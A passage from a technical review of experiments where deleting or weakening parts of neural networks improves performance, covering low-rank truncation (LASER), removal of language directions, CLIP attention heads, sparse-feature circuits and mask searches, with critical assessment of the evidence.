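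A model without MLPs has to store both in its attention weights, but the two can still be separable. For a simplified model with two ordinary tokens and a noise rate between 0.2 and 0.4, Chen and colleagues proved that the weaker of the weight matrix's two components stores the noise. With that component deleted, the model's probability of predicting noise shrinks towards zero as training continues, even though the training data still contain noise.

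### Low-rank truncation of language models

The stripped-down model was meant to explain LASER, a method Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) introduced in *The Truth is in There*. LASER uses singular value decomposition to write a weight matrix as a sum of simple terms. Each term links one direction in the input to one direction in the output, and its singular value gives the strength of the link. LASER keeps the strongest terms of a single matrix and deletes the rest, often more than four fifths of them. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of layer, matrix and number of terms on 20% of each dataset, then tested the best one on the remaining 80%.

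The main example was GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters, tested on CounterFact, a set of questions about facts such as a person's mother tongue. Truncating one MLP matrix in a late layer raised accuracy from 13.3% to 24.1%. Truncating matrices in early layers hurt performance, and truncating attention matrices gave much smaller gains.

GPT-J's training data are public, so Sharma and colleagues could also measure how the change affected the model's performance on them. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose from 4.8 to 5.0, which is an increase of about 0.04 in the loss. As in the linear model, accuracy on the target improved while the training loss got slightly worse.

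Sharma and colleagues then ran the model with only the weak terms of the matrix. On questions LASER had corrected, these terms produced either common words such as "the" and "of" or wrong answers of the right kind, such as the wrong language. The intact model had mostly answered these questions with common words. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the matrix holds several conflicting answers, which combine into a generic one. The gains were also largest for facts that appear rarely in the training data, where a pooled weight should fit worst.

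The common words are reasonable predictions in ordinary text. Chen and colleagues gave Pythia-1B, another open model, the words "Madrid is located in". It assigned a probability of 0.499 to "the" and 0.079 to "Spain". After truncation, the figures were 0.027 and 0.300. But the intact model continued with "the north of Spain", which is normal English, though geographically wrong. When the prompt ended in "the country of", the intact model predicted "Spain". The deleted terms helped it predict ordinary prose, where "the" is a very good guess after "in", while the quiz format rewards giving the answer immediately.

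Copies of Pythia saved throughout training show the same order of learning as the small transformer. Pythia learned to predict "the" after about ten steps, long before it learned the right answers. The second test used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". For the first thousand steps, the model consistently gave "the" a higher probability than the right name. At 14,000 steps, the right name was 2.3 times as likely as "the" in the intact model and 12.3 times as likely after truncation.

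LASER can also be interpreted as denoising rather than domain adaptation. Sharma and colleagues describe it that way, as does *TRAWL* (2024), a later paper on compressing weights. Deleting the weak terms would raise perplexity on the training data even if they contained only accidents of the training sample. Perplexity on unseen text of the same kind would distinguish the two interpretations, because it should rise only if the terms are useful for that kind of text.

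#### How general the gains are

In the original experiments, LASER raised accuracy in 22 of 24 combinations of three models and eight datasets. In six of these 22, the loss on the same questions also rose. GPT-J's largest gain was in predicting a person's gender from a short biography, where accuracy rose from 70.9% to 97.5% but loss rose from 3.86 to 4.20. On CounterFact, loss fell from 5.78 to 5.05.

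Chen and colleagues tested LASER on newer models with GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the change in accuracy after truncation, in percentage points.

| | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | +10.1 | +2.2 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.4 | +0.7 | −1.7 | −2.2 |
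| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +1.0 | +0.9 | −0.8 | −2.7 |

Apart from the 10.1-point change for Phi-3, these changes are small enough that sampling noise could explain many of them. However, they switch sign at the same point in all three models. This would make sense if truncation adapts a model to the task, because worked examples do that too, and with enough of them truncation only removes something useful. All three models achieved their best overall score when intact.

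*Compress to Impress* (Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up co-written by Sharma, also attributes the gains largely to format. It found that 100 examples of a task were enough to choose which matrix to truncate and by how much, and argues that this is because prompts within a dataset share the same template. The explanation is plausible, but the finding is weak evidence for it, because 100 examples can also identify the best of a few dozen candidates when the differences are ten points or more, whatever causes them.

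To avoid testing every matrix, Sreeram and colleagues calculated the slope of the target loss with respect to each singular value. This applies the slope argument directly to the target domain, where weakening a term should help if its slope is positive. However, their written rule selects the matrices with the most negative slopes, for which weakening should do harm. Perhaps the code uses the opposite sign, or perhaps a large slope of either sign marks matrices that matter for the task, and the accuracy check that follows screens out changes that do harm. With five matrices chosen this way, GPT-J gained 5.7 points on average, compared with 8.2 for the full search. Most of the shortfall came from the gender task, where the method missed the best matrix and reached 81.0% instead of 97.5%.

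Sreeram and colleagues also split each matrix into blocks of rows and truncated the blocks separately, which raised the average gain to 11.9 points. Their headline improvement over LASER, 24.6 points, comes from a logical inference benchmark on which GPT-J's accuracy rose from 37.1% to 62.9%. The benchmark has only two possible answers, and these two accuracies add up to exactly 100%. RoBERTa, a very different model, also started at 37.1%. Most likely, the intact models gave the same answer to every question, and truncation made GPT-J always give the other one. This would be a kind of adaptation, since the other answer is more common in the benchmark, but not better reasoning.

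### Language-specific directions

Languages are convenient training domains to study because researchers know which language each text is in and can translate the same problem into all of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) looked for features of Llama 3.2 1B that are specific to one of 15 languages. A feature qualified if it was active in at least 98% of the examples in its language and less than half as often in every other language. Of about two million features, 540 qualified.

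Suppressing the features of one language raised perplexity in that language but had relatively little effect on the others. The linear model predicts this, because a feature that is almost inactive in a domain has a *v*ₜ near zero there. Features that serve only one domain are therefore poor candidates for explaining an improvement in another. A good candidate has to be active in several domains but useful in only some of them.

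#### Removing language to improve reasoning

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, removed directions of this kind. They took the network's internal activity at the last token of each prompt and averaged it by language, separately for each layer. From the averages for 11 languages they extracted a component common to all of them and a small set of directions along which the languages differ. If the columns of a matrix *U* are these directions, the intervention replaces the activity *h* with

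*h*′ = *h* − *λUU*ᵀ*h*,

where *λ* sets how much of the language component to remove. Zhao and colleagues used a positive *λ* in the middle layers. In the upper layers they amplified the component instead, to keep the model answering in the language of the question. They expected an improvement because they think of language and reasoning as separable, with language signals interfering in the middle of the network.

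Average accuracy rose in all ten models tested, by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points on MGSM (250 grade-school mathematics problems in each of the 11 languages), 1.0 to 5.9 points on a commonsense test, and 0.5 to 4.0 points on a knowledge test. The intervention raised the MGSM accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters from 55.8% to 59.0%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems brought the same model to 60.3%, while fine-tuning on translated solutions reduced its accuracy to 49.1%.

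Zhao and colleagues also varied *λ* in three models. Accuracy rose as they removed more of the language component and fell when they added to it, which is better evidence than a result from a single setting. But the models also increasingly answered in English, whatever the language of the question. English scores rose too in many cases, for instance from 73% to 78% for Qwen2.5-7B on the commonsense test. It is hard to see why English should benefit if the problem is that less common languages interfere with reasoning learned mostly in English.

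In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) investigated the switch to English by testing 37 versions of the intervention on Qwen2.5-7B. They counted the answers that were both correct and in the language of the question. All figures are percentages of the MGSM answers.

| | Correct | In the question's language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
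| Version with the highest accuracy | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
| Version with the most answers meeting both conditions | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

The most accurate version gained three points by answering one question in five in the wrong language. Removing a single direction (last row) improved both accuracy and the combined score by about 1.6 points. That gain may be real, but this version was the best of 37, and Punglia and colleagues chose and evaluated it on the same problems. Only three versions beat the intact model on the combined score.

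Response length may account for some of the extra correct answers. Punglia and colleagues cut off all responses at 512 tokens, and the intact model reached this limit in 79% of its Telugu answers and 37% of its Bengali ones. Text in these scripts typically takes more tokens than the same text in English, so a model that switches to English may finish more of its solutions.

Changing the prompt had a similar effect. Punglia and colleagues left each question in its original language but replaced the eight worked examples and the words that introduce the answer with Chinese or English versions. Across nine other languages, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 3.4 points with Chinese and 1.8 with English, compared with 0.9 for Zhao and colleagues' intervention. Nearly all the answers to the Chinese prompts were in the wrong language. For another model, GLM-Z1, they used English examples and explicitly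 asked it to answer in the language of the question. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 74.6%, and slightly more answers were in the right language. The model evidently had the ability already, and an English context was enough to make it use that ability.

Zhao and colleagues used different settings, so this does not refute their results. They reported that Qwen2.5-7B answered in the right language more often after the intervention (84% of the time, up from 80%). But their released code chooses *λ* separately for each language by maximising a combination of accuracy and language match. If they chose *λ* this way on the test problems themselves, the published figures overstate the gain, and most of the gains in mathematics are already small. Punglia and colleagues caution that the released code may not be the version used for the paper.

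The intervention also probably does not remove a model's knowledge of the language. Punglia and colleagues completely removed the directions in one layer and trained a linear classifier on what was left. The classifier still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time in all four models they examined, so any improvement does not come from making the network's activity independent of language. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) reports similarly modest results for changing individual neurons, with a difference of less than one point of accuracy for less common languages on tests of inference and question answering.

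#### Removing language to improve search

Even completely erasing a feature may not improve performance. Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, studied two models that match captions to images and do far worse in languages such as Swahili than in English. They erased everything in the output that a linear classifier could use to identify the language. The classifier's accuracy fell from over 99% to about chance, but image search accuracy in the weaker languages changed by at most 1.5 points, about as much as when they removed 12 random directions. The cause of the poor results lay earlier in the network. When they replaced the vector summarising a Swahili caption three layers before the output with the one for its English translation, accuracy in one of the models rose from 22.1% to 69.1%.

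The language signal was probably harmless here because the test evaluates one language at a time. All the candidate captions for an image carry nearly the same language component, so it hardly affects their ranking. In the linear model, the feature is strongly active but does not vary among the candidates, so *v*ₜ is again close to zero.

When a collection contains documents in several languages, the candidates do differ in this component, and removing it brings large gains. In *LangSAE Editing*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of multilingual-e5-large, a model that turns texts into vectors so that a search engine can find the documents closest to a query. They removed the features that were active in at least 99.9% of the texts in a language, including features shared by several languages. They tested the edited vectors on collections in which every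 relevant passage exists in all the languages (ten in one benchmark, six in the other). Their main measure is nDCG, which is 1 when all the relevant passages come first.

| | Belebele (10 languages) | XQuAD (6 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.536 | 0.714 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction, nothing removed | 0.541 | 0.720 |
| Language features removed | 0.653 | 0.861 |

Kim and colleagues report results for both the original model and the plain reconstruction, which are missing from the Chronos study. Reconstruction accounts for almost none of the gain. Removing the vectors' dominant directions without regard to language gave only 0.539 and 0.716, so a general clean-up of the vectors does not account for the gain either.

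Kim and colleagues also found that, with the original vectors, a Chinese query on Belebele returned an average of 17 irrelevant Chinese passages in the top 20 results. Without the language features, it returned five. A language match is a useful clue when queries and relevant documents usually share a language, but in these collections it doesn't indicate relevance, so its best weight is near zero. The main experiments all use mixed collections, so they don't show how much the same change would harm search within one language. The benefit on Belebele also varied widely by query language. The score rose from 0.340 to 0.695 for Chinese, from 0.732 to 0.764 for English, and from 0.274 to 0.277 for Russian.

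## Attention heads and features tied to background, style or spurious cues

Backgrounds can mislead an image classifier, much as a shared language misleads search in a mixed-language collection. Cows usually appear on grass, so a classifier trained on ordinary photographs learns to treat grass as evidence for a cow and may fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Researchers call grass a spurious cue because it predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means.

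Suppose a model's only feature is such a cue, the cue and the label each take the value +1 or −1, and they match in 95% of the training examples. The weight with the lowest squared error is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. As in the earlier linear model, removing the feature helps when its best weight on the test data is less than half the trained weight, or 0.45. This happens when the cue matches the label in fewer than 72.5% of the test examples, so removing it can help even when it matches in well over half of them.

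The arithmetic is the same for a feature that serves another training domain, but the reason for the mismatch is different. A preference for "the" after "in" is correct in ordinary prose, so removing a feature like this should reduce accuracy in the domain it serves. Grass doesn't make an animal a cow. The two are associated because of where people take photographs, and the association fails for some cows within a single dataset. Removing a spurious cue like this should therefore raise accuracy on images in that dataset where the cue and the label disagree, and lower it where they agree.

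In *Context is All You Need*, Delanois, Joshi and colleagues (2026) showed VGG19, a standard image classifier, a picture of a cow on a beach, which it classified as a French bulldog. They averaged the network's internal activity over six to eight pictures of farms, and did the same for beaches and cities. Shifting the cow picture's activity towards the farm average produced the right answer, but only within a narrow range of shift strengths. When they also shifted it away from the beach average, the range widened and the network became more confident. Shifting towards the city average instead never produced the right answer, with or without the shift away from the beach average, so subtracting the misleading context was apparently not enough by itself. The test used a single image, and the intervention is less precise than an ablation, because an average over beach pictures contains everything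 those pictures have in common.

### How CLIP classifies an image

Most experiments on removing such cues from image models use CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions from the web. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors in the same space. Training moved each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

This lets CLIP classify images without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user inserts each class name into a template such as "An image of a ...", and the text encoder turns the resulting sentences into vectors. CLIP outputs the class whose vector has the smallest angle to the image's vector. Image search works the same way, with a caption as the query and many images as candidates.

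The image encoder in these experiments is a transformer that cuts the image into patches and treats each patch as a token. It also adds a class token, whose final vector represents the whole image. Each layer adds its update to the residual stream, so this vector is a sum of direct contributions from the attention heads and MLPs (apart from a normalisation step that can be folded into the terms). A researcher can remove one head's direct contribution by replacing its term in the sum.

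In CLIP, a cue that is spurious for one task can be a useful feature for another. Many captions mention where a picture was taken, so a head that registers location was useful in training. It causes errors only when CLIP is used to identify the kind of bird in a picture.

### Removing heads that register location

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) reports the earliest of these experiments, which labelled heads automatically with sentences. The algorithm starts with a pool of 3,498 short image descriptions, mostly written by ChatGPT. For each head, it picks the description whose direction captures the most variation in the head's output across images. It then removes that direction from the output and picks the next description in the same way. For one head in the large version of CLIP, the top descriptions included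 "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". Another head's descriptions were all places, such as Arizona, Cyprus and Seoul. Many heads had no clear theme.

They tested the labels on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and models often get it wrong when the background doesn't match the bird. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

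Gandelsman and colleagues read the descriptions, marked every head that seemed to respond to geography or the type of location, and replaced these heads' direct contributions with their averages over ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As a control, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

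| CLIP version | Intact | Best of five random removals | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| Large | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 |
| Huge | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 |

In all three versions, removing the location heads worked better than the best random removal, so the labels contain information about which heads cause the errors. But in the large version, one random removal raised the worst group's accuracy by 10 points, compared with 25 for removing the location heads. The task has only two possible answers, so any change that shifts the scores towards the answer the worst group needs will raise that group's accuracy, regardless of what the removed heads detect. The margin over the random removals, about 15 points in the large version and 5 to 6 in the others, is therefore a better estimate of what the location labels contributed than the full gain.

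A label such as "location" may also be too simple. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) found that some attention-head activity on Waterbirds encodes the association between the background and the kind of bird, rather than the background alone. Sentence labels do not distinguish the two, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to correct the association and keep CLIP's knowledge of backgrounds.

#### Visual style

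Wang and Kang (2024), in *Attention Head Purification*, tested whether dropping heads also helps when the visual style changes. Their main test was OfficeHome, which has 65 kinds of object in four domains, including clip art. They ranked CLIP's heads by importance in several ways and dropped the least important first. One ranking used the sentence labels from Gandelsman and colleagues. For another, they learned a probability of keeping each head from three of the domains and tested on the fourth. They report that accuracy on unseen domains improved when they chose the heads appropriately.

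The more precise figures come from a softer intervention, in which each head gets a learned weight that can strengthen or weaken it. The training objective for these weights includes a term that favours features with similar distributions across domains. With the rest of CLIP frozen, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 83.6% on OfficeHome and from 57.7% to 58.2% on DomainNet, a larger benchmark of the same type.

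Wang and Kang also compared soft weights with full removal while fine-tuning CLIP by training small additions to each head.

| | OfficeHome | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 85.0 | 58.8 |
| Fine-tuning with heads switched fully on or off | 85.4 | 57.7 |
| Fine-tuning with soft weights on heads | 87.0 | 61.1 |

Switching heads off gained 0.4 points on one benchmark and lost 1.1 on the other, while reweighting them gained at least two points on both. This fits the linear model, in which the best weight for a new domain is rarely exactly zero. A head that responds to style or background probably also contributes useful information about the object.

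### Searching all the heads for harmful ones

Gandelsman and colleagues started with a cue they wanted to remove. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the Attention Ablation Technique, which searches all of CLIP's image encoder for heads whose suppression improves image retrieval.

The technique reduces a head's attention to the image patches rather than deleting its output. At each position, a head distributes attention weights that sum to one over the class token and all the patches. Lin and colleagues multiply the patch weights by a factor *β*, normally 0.1, and then rescale all the weights to sum to one again. For example, if a head gives the class token a weight of 0.2 and the patches a total of 0.8, the first step reduces the patches' total to 0.08. Rescaling then gives the class token 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71, and the patches about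 0.29. The head still produces an output of normal size, but it passes on much less information from the patches. When Lin and colleagues lowered *β* from 1 to 0.02, performance peaked at 0.1 and then declined.

Their first experiment used a Chinese version of CLIP with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They suppressed each of the 144 heads in turn and used Chinese captions to search for images in COCO-CN, a set of everyday photographs. They measured mean recall, which averages how often the right image came first, in the top five and in the top ten. The intact model scored 79.9. Suppressing one head in the last layer raised this to 81.1, the best single result, while suppressing the most harmful head to remove lowered it by 3.7 points. Most heads made little difference.

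Lin and colleagues then suppressed all the heads that had individually improved the score. Recall rose from 79.9 to 82.5 on the validation images used to choose the heads, and from 81.1 to 82.6 on separate test images. The test gain is the fairer measure, since a search over 144 heads will also pick some that helped by chance. The gains were far from additive, but the single-head results were a usable guide to which heads to suppress together.

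The full technique replaces this simple rule with two ways of searching for a good combination of heads, each using 1,000 images with captions. The first is a genetic algorithm, which starts with many random lists of heads to suppress and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. The best lists are those that move each caption closer to its own image than to the most similar wrong image. The second method learns a separate *β* for every head by gradient descent. The genetic search suppressed about 31% of the heads in the base version of CLIP and 40% in the largest.

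For English captions on the MS COCO benchmark, the genetic search raised the base model's mean recall from 58.9 to 61.5, and the gradient search raised it to 60.9. The largest gain was 11.1 points, for the biggest Chinese model at finding captions for images. The choice of heads also transferred between collections of photographs. Choosing heads on COCO-CN raised recall on a different Chinese benchmark from 80.4 to 82.9, close to the 83.3 that Lin and colleagues reached by choosing heads on that benchmark's own images.

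#### Better on photographs, worse on pictures of code

Lin and colleagues chose which heads to suppress using only MS COCO photographs, then tested the same suppressed heads on ReCoS, a benchmark that covers more kinds of image. Nine of its twelve subsets contain natural images, such as landscapes, film scenes and portraits. The other three contain pictures of program code, calculations and Chinese text on plain backgrounds. The table shows how often the right image came first, in percent.

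| | Intact | Genetic search | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images, average of nine subsets | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.5 |
| Scenes (one of the nine) | 87.0 | 89.0 | 88.0 |
| Text recognition (one of the nine) | 77.0 | 81.3 | 79.7 |
| Non-natural images, average of three subsets | 17.1 | 14.6 | 14.3 |
| Code | 27.7 | 20.3 | 22.3 |
| Calculations | 21.0 | 21.3 | 18.3 |
| Translation of Chinese text | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

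Under both searches, all nine natural subsets improved and the average for non-natural images fell. Implicit domain adaptation would produce this pattern. This kind of measurement is missing for Chronos.

Lin and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. These images differ greatly from the photographs on which they had chosen the heads, and code, calculation and translation require reasoning that CLIP never learned. The first reason is the better explanation, because the intact model also lacked this reasoning, so its absence explains why the scores are low but not why they fell. They found similar limits on Cola, a benchmark of compound descriptions, where accuracy improved by about two points on most sets of real photographs but did not improve on computer-generated scenes of simple objects.

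With the genetic search, nearly all of the decline comes from code, so the evidence for harm is narrower than it appears from the averages. If each of the three non-natural subsets has 300 queries, which fits their scores, the decline on code is 22 queries, somewhat more than sampling noise would normally produce. It's unclear whether the suppressed heads were specifically useful for code. Suppressing almost a third of a network's heads may cause general damage, which the search would avoid on photographs but not detect elsewhere. Suppressing the same number of random heads and testing on code would distinguish these explanations, but Lin and colleagues do not report such a control.

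It is also not obvious what the heads respond to. Performance fell on the code subset but rose by more than four points on text recognition, which suggests that the search did not simply suppress heads for reading text. The scenes subset improved too, which suggests that the search did not mainly suppress heads that respond to backgrounds.

### Judging a feature before removing it

Lin and colleagues suggest that harmful heads may encode "domain biases or spurious cues", or noise from the training data. But their search identifies these heads only by the improvement from suppressing them, so calling the cues "spurious" restates that result without explaining it. Any head would count as harmful if the score happened to rise without it, and the results on code suggest that some of these heads are useful for other images.

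Wang and Kang offer more evidence, because they looked at where the heads attend. In their examples, the least important heads attend mostly to the background, and the most important one attends to the object. However, they examined the heads after ranking them, and showed only a few. Background fills much of most photographs, so many heads will attend to it, including some useful ones. To show that attention to the background explains the harm, a study would need to compare all the heads or, preferably, predict from the attention maps which ones to remove.

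The objection is weaker against the Waterbirds experiment, because Gandelsman and colleagues chose the heads by their sentence labels, and accuracy could have stayed the same or fallen. They already knew that Waterbirds has misleading backgrounds by design, so the experiment does more to confirm the heads' labels than to reveal a spurious cue.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, in which a person inspects the features behind a classifier's decisions and removes the ones that seem irrelevant to the task. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short professional biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did, and nothing in the data indicated which the classifier should use. The test data contained equal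 numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

The classifier was linear and sat on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Using sparse autoencoders and gradients, Marks and colleagues estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's performance on the training data. For each of the 67 features with a large enough effect, they read the passages of general text that activated it most and looked at which words it made more likely. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including features that promote words associated with women, and removed them. They used no labelled test data to make these choices.

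Marks and colleagues also avoid the baseline problem that arose in the Chronos experiment. They treat the reconstruction error as a separate part of the network and leave it in place when they remove features. With no features removed, the features and the error add up exactly to the original activity, so the baseline is the unpatched model.

The table gives results in percent on the balanced test data. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, with professor counted as male and nurse as female. A classifier that ignores gender would score 50 there.

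| | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels in the test data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen in the same way | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Oracle: trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

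Removing the features raised profession accuracy by 26.6 points, which general disruption is very unlikely to explain. Random damage to the classifier would tend to move both profession and gender accuracy towards 50%, but here gender accuracy fell almost to chance while profession accuracy rose. Selecting features by human judgement worked as well overall as selecting them by their measured effect on gender accuracy, and it worked better for the worst group.

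After the gender features were removed, retraining on the original, fully confounded data closed the gap to the oracle, a classifier trained on balanced data. The original classifier had probably relied on both gender and profession, so its weights on the remaining features still suited a network that had both. Retraining adjusted these weights while the gender features were unavailable. Ablation alone may therefore understate how much a spurious cue harmed performance, because the rest of the network is still adapted to its presence.

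SHIFT is the best evidence here that people can identify features as spurious before seeing whether removing them helps. The test wasn't completely blind, since Marks and colleagues had built the dataset and knew that gender was the unwanted cue. It also covered only one pair of professions in a very small model, and gender and profession were perfectly correlated by design. Correlations in ordinary training data are weaker, and the examples that break them already push the network to rely on something else, so removing a cue should help less.

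#### Later versions of the test

In some later studies on the same biographies, the label is less independent of the result. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaces the human judge with a search. It ranks features by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data, tries removing between one and 200 of them, and keeps the number that gives the highest profession accuracy on a development set. This is a reasonable way to compare autoencoders, but it means that features count as spurious partly because removing them improves profession accuracy.

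*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates the method in two ways. In the first, a language model judges which features are irrelevant, so judging still comes before measuring. In the second, the researchers train a classifier to recognise the unwanted cue and remove the features it relies on most, which requires knowing the cue and having labels for it. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), people again inspect the features, but they look specifically for ones that correlate with gender. This method needs fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT. However, it is tested on removing a known cue, whereas Marks and colleagues wanted a method that could find a cue nobody had named in advance.

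### Removing components that depend on the choice of examples

Researchers can choose components by their stability, meaning whether they still seem important when the sample changes, without judging what the components mean. If a component seems important for recognising crocodiles only when certain crocodile pictures are in the sample, it may respond to something those pictures share, such as a bird in the background. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a procedure for finding circuits, the parts of a network that are sufficient for a particular task.

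Anani and colleagues used 50 ImageNet pictures of one class to score the 3,840 channels at the outputs of four blocks of ResNet-101, an image classifier. (A channel is a neuron applied at every position in the image.) An ordinary circuit keeps the highest-scoring fraction of channels and sets the others to zero. To obtain a certified circuit, they repeated the selection 1,000 times, each time giving each picture a 60% chance of being deleted. They kept a channel only if they could conclude with high statistical confidence that the selection would include it more than 95% of the time.

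The procedure comes with a guarantee. If *p* is the probability of deleting a picture and *τ* is the required frequency, then the decisions to include or exclude a channel stay the same after any

*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*⌋

additions, deletions or replacements of pictures, where the brackets mean rounding down. With *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95, the ratio is about 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. It applies to the choice of channels and does not promise better accuracy.

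Accuracy nevertheless seemed to improve greatly, especially on unusual images. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over the circuits for different classes.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78 | 83 | 95 |
| ImageNet-C (here, blurred images) | 57 | 72 | 92 |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings, poses and weather) | 20 | 73 | 93 |
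| ImageNet-A (images selected because classifiers fail on them) | 7 | 60 | 94 |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside ImageNet's classes) | 81 | 93 | 98 |

Anani and colleagues conclude that the unstable channels are actively harmful. For the class "digital watch", the remaining channels respond to watch faces and dials, while many of the dropped ones respond to hands and wrists, which often appear with a watch but aren't part of it. They selected channels by stability before looking at what the channels respond to, which partly answers the objection about labels.

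However, the accuracy figures don't show that the classifier improved. Each circuit was built for one class and scored only on pictures of that class, so a network that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100% as a crocodile circuit. The results on ImageNet-O suggest that something like this happened. Its images show objects outside ImageNet's classes, so no answer is correct, and the score can only measure how often the network gives the label the dataset assigns to each image. The certified circuits gave that label 98% of the time. Evidently they often name their class when the object is absent, which could also explain a high score on ImageNet-A. To show better recognition, Anani and colleagues would also have to report how often a crocodile circuit answers "crocodile" to pictures of other things.

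The advantage over ordinary circuits is also much smaller in ViT-B/16, an image transformer, where the best accuracies of the two kinds of circuit differ by at most about two points. For every network and test set, the published figure is the highest accuracy over all circuit sizes, so the test results determined how many channels to remove.

Anani and colleagues ran a fairer test on the language model GPT-2 Small, this time removing connections between components. As in the sentence about Mary and John, the model had to supply the name of the other person. The right answer changes from prompt to prompt, so always giving the same one would fail. On 100 prompts with distracting clauses of a kind absent from the prompts used to find the circuit, the full model got 79 right, the ordinary circuit 85 and the certified circuit 91. The certified circuit's gain of 12 prompts over the full model is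 evidence that removing unstable connections can help when the data shifts, but its size is uncertain because they tried nine combinations of *p* and *τ* and reported the best one for each test. On the other two tasks, the full model already scored 98% or more, which left almost no room for improvement.

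## Choosing which layers and neurons to delete for one task

Gandelsman and colleagues chose which heads to remove by reading labels, and Anani and colleagues chose channels by checking how stable each one's importance was. Other methods instead try many deletions and keep those that raise accuracy on the target task. These searches have produced some of the largest gains from removal, but the gains are hard to interpret because choosing deletions by their score on target data is itself a form of training.

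A mask is a list that assigns each component a 1 if it stays and a 0 if it is deleted. A search over deletions keeps the weights fixed and looks for the mask with the lowest loss or the highest accuracy. The mask is therefore the learned parameter, as the weights are in ordinary training.

Like other learned parameters, a mask can overfit. Suppose that none of a network's 32 layers is harmful, and that deleting any one of them flips 10% of 500 answers between right and wrong at random. The resulting change in accuracy then has a standard deviation of √(0.1/500), or 1.4 percentage points. If the effects of the deletions are independent, the best of the 32 will appear to raise accuracy by about three points, and the gain will disappear on new questions.

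### Masks as an alternative to fine-tuning

Masks began as a low-overhead way to adapt a network to new tasks. *Piggyback* (Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, 2018) froze the weights of VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. For each new task, it trained only a new final layer and a mask over the individual weights.

Because a switch that can only be 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, they gave each weight a score, initially 0.01, and kept the weight as long as its score was at least 0.005. At each training step they adjusted the score using the derivative of the loss with respect to the switch. For an intact weight *W*ᵢⱼ, this derivative is *W*ᵢⱼ*G*ᵢⱼ, one term of the slope *L*′(1). On a new task these terms are generally not zero, and if a weight's term stays positive, its score eventually falls below 0.005 and the weight is removed.

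The table gives error rates in percent, and the share of weights that the mask deleted.

| | New final layer only | Mask and new final layer | Full fine-tuning | Weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 20.01 | 7.19 | 7.35 | 4.51 |
| Birds | 36.49 | 20.99 | 21.30 | 14.09 |
| Cars | 54.66 | 11.87 | 12.49 | 17.03 |
| Sketches | 58.53 | 22.70 | 23.54 | 27.23 |
| Paintings | 49.53 | 29.91 | 29.84 | 34.14 |

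Deleting weights worked about as well as retraining all of them. In deeper networks, fine-tuning kept a lead of roughly two points.

Mallya and colleagues also trained masks for a network with random weights. The masked network identified the right species in 34% of the bird pictures, compared with 0.5% for guessing among 200 species. The underlying weights were untrained, so the deleted ones could not have served another domain or duplicated a learned signal. Some of this accuracy must come from the new final layer, and the paper doesn't report that layer's accuracy without a mask. Still, the result suggests that choosing from enough possible deletions can produce useful features even when nothing in the network is harmful.

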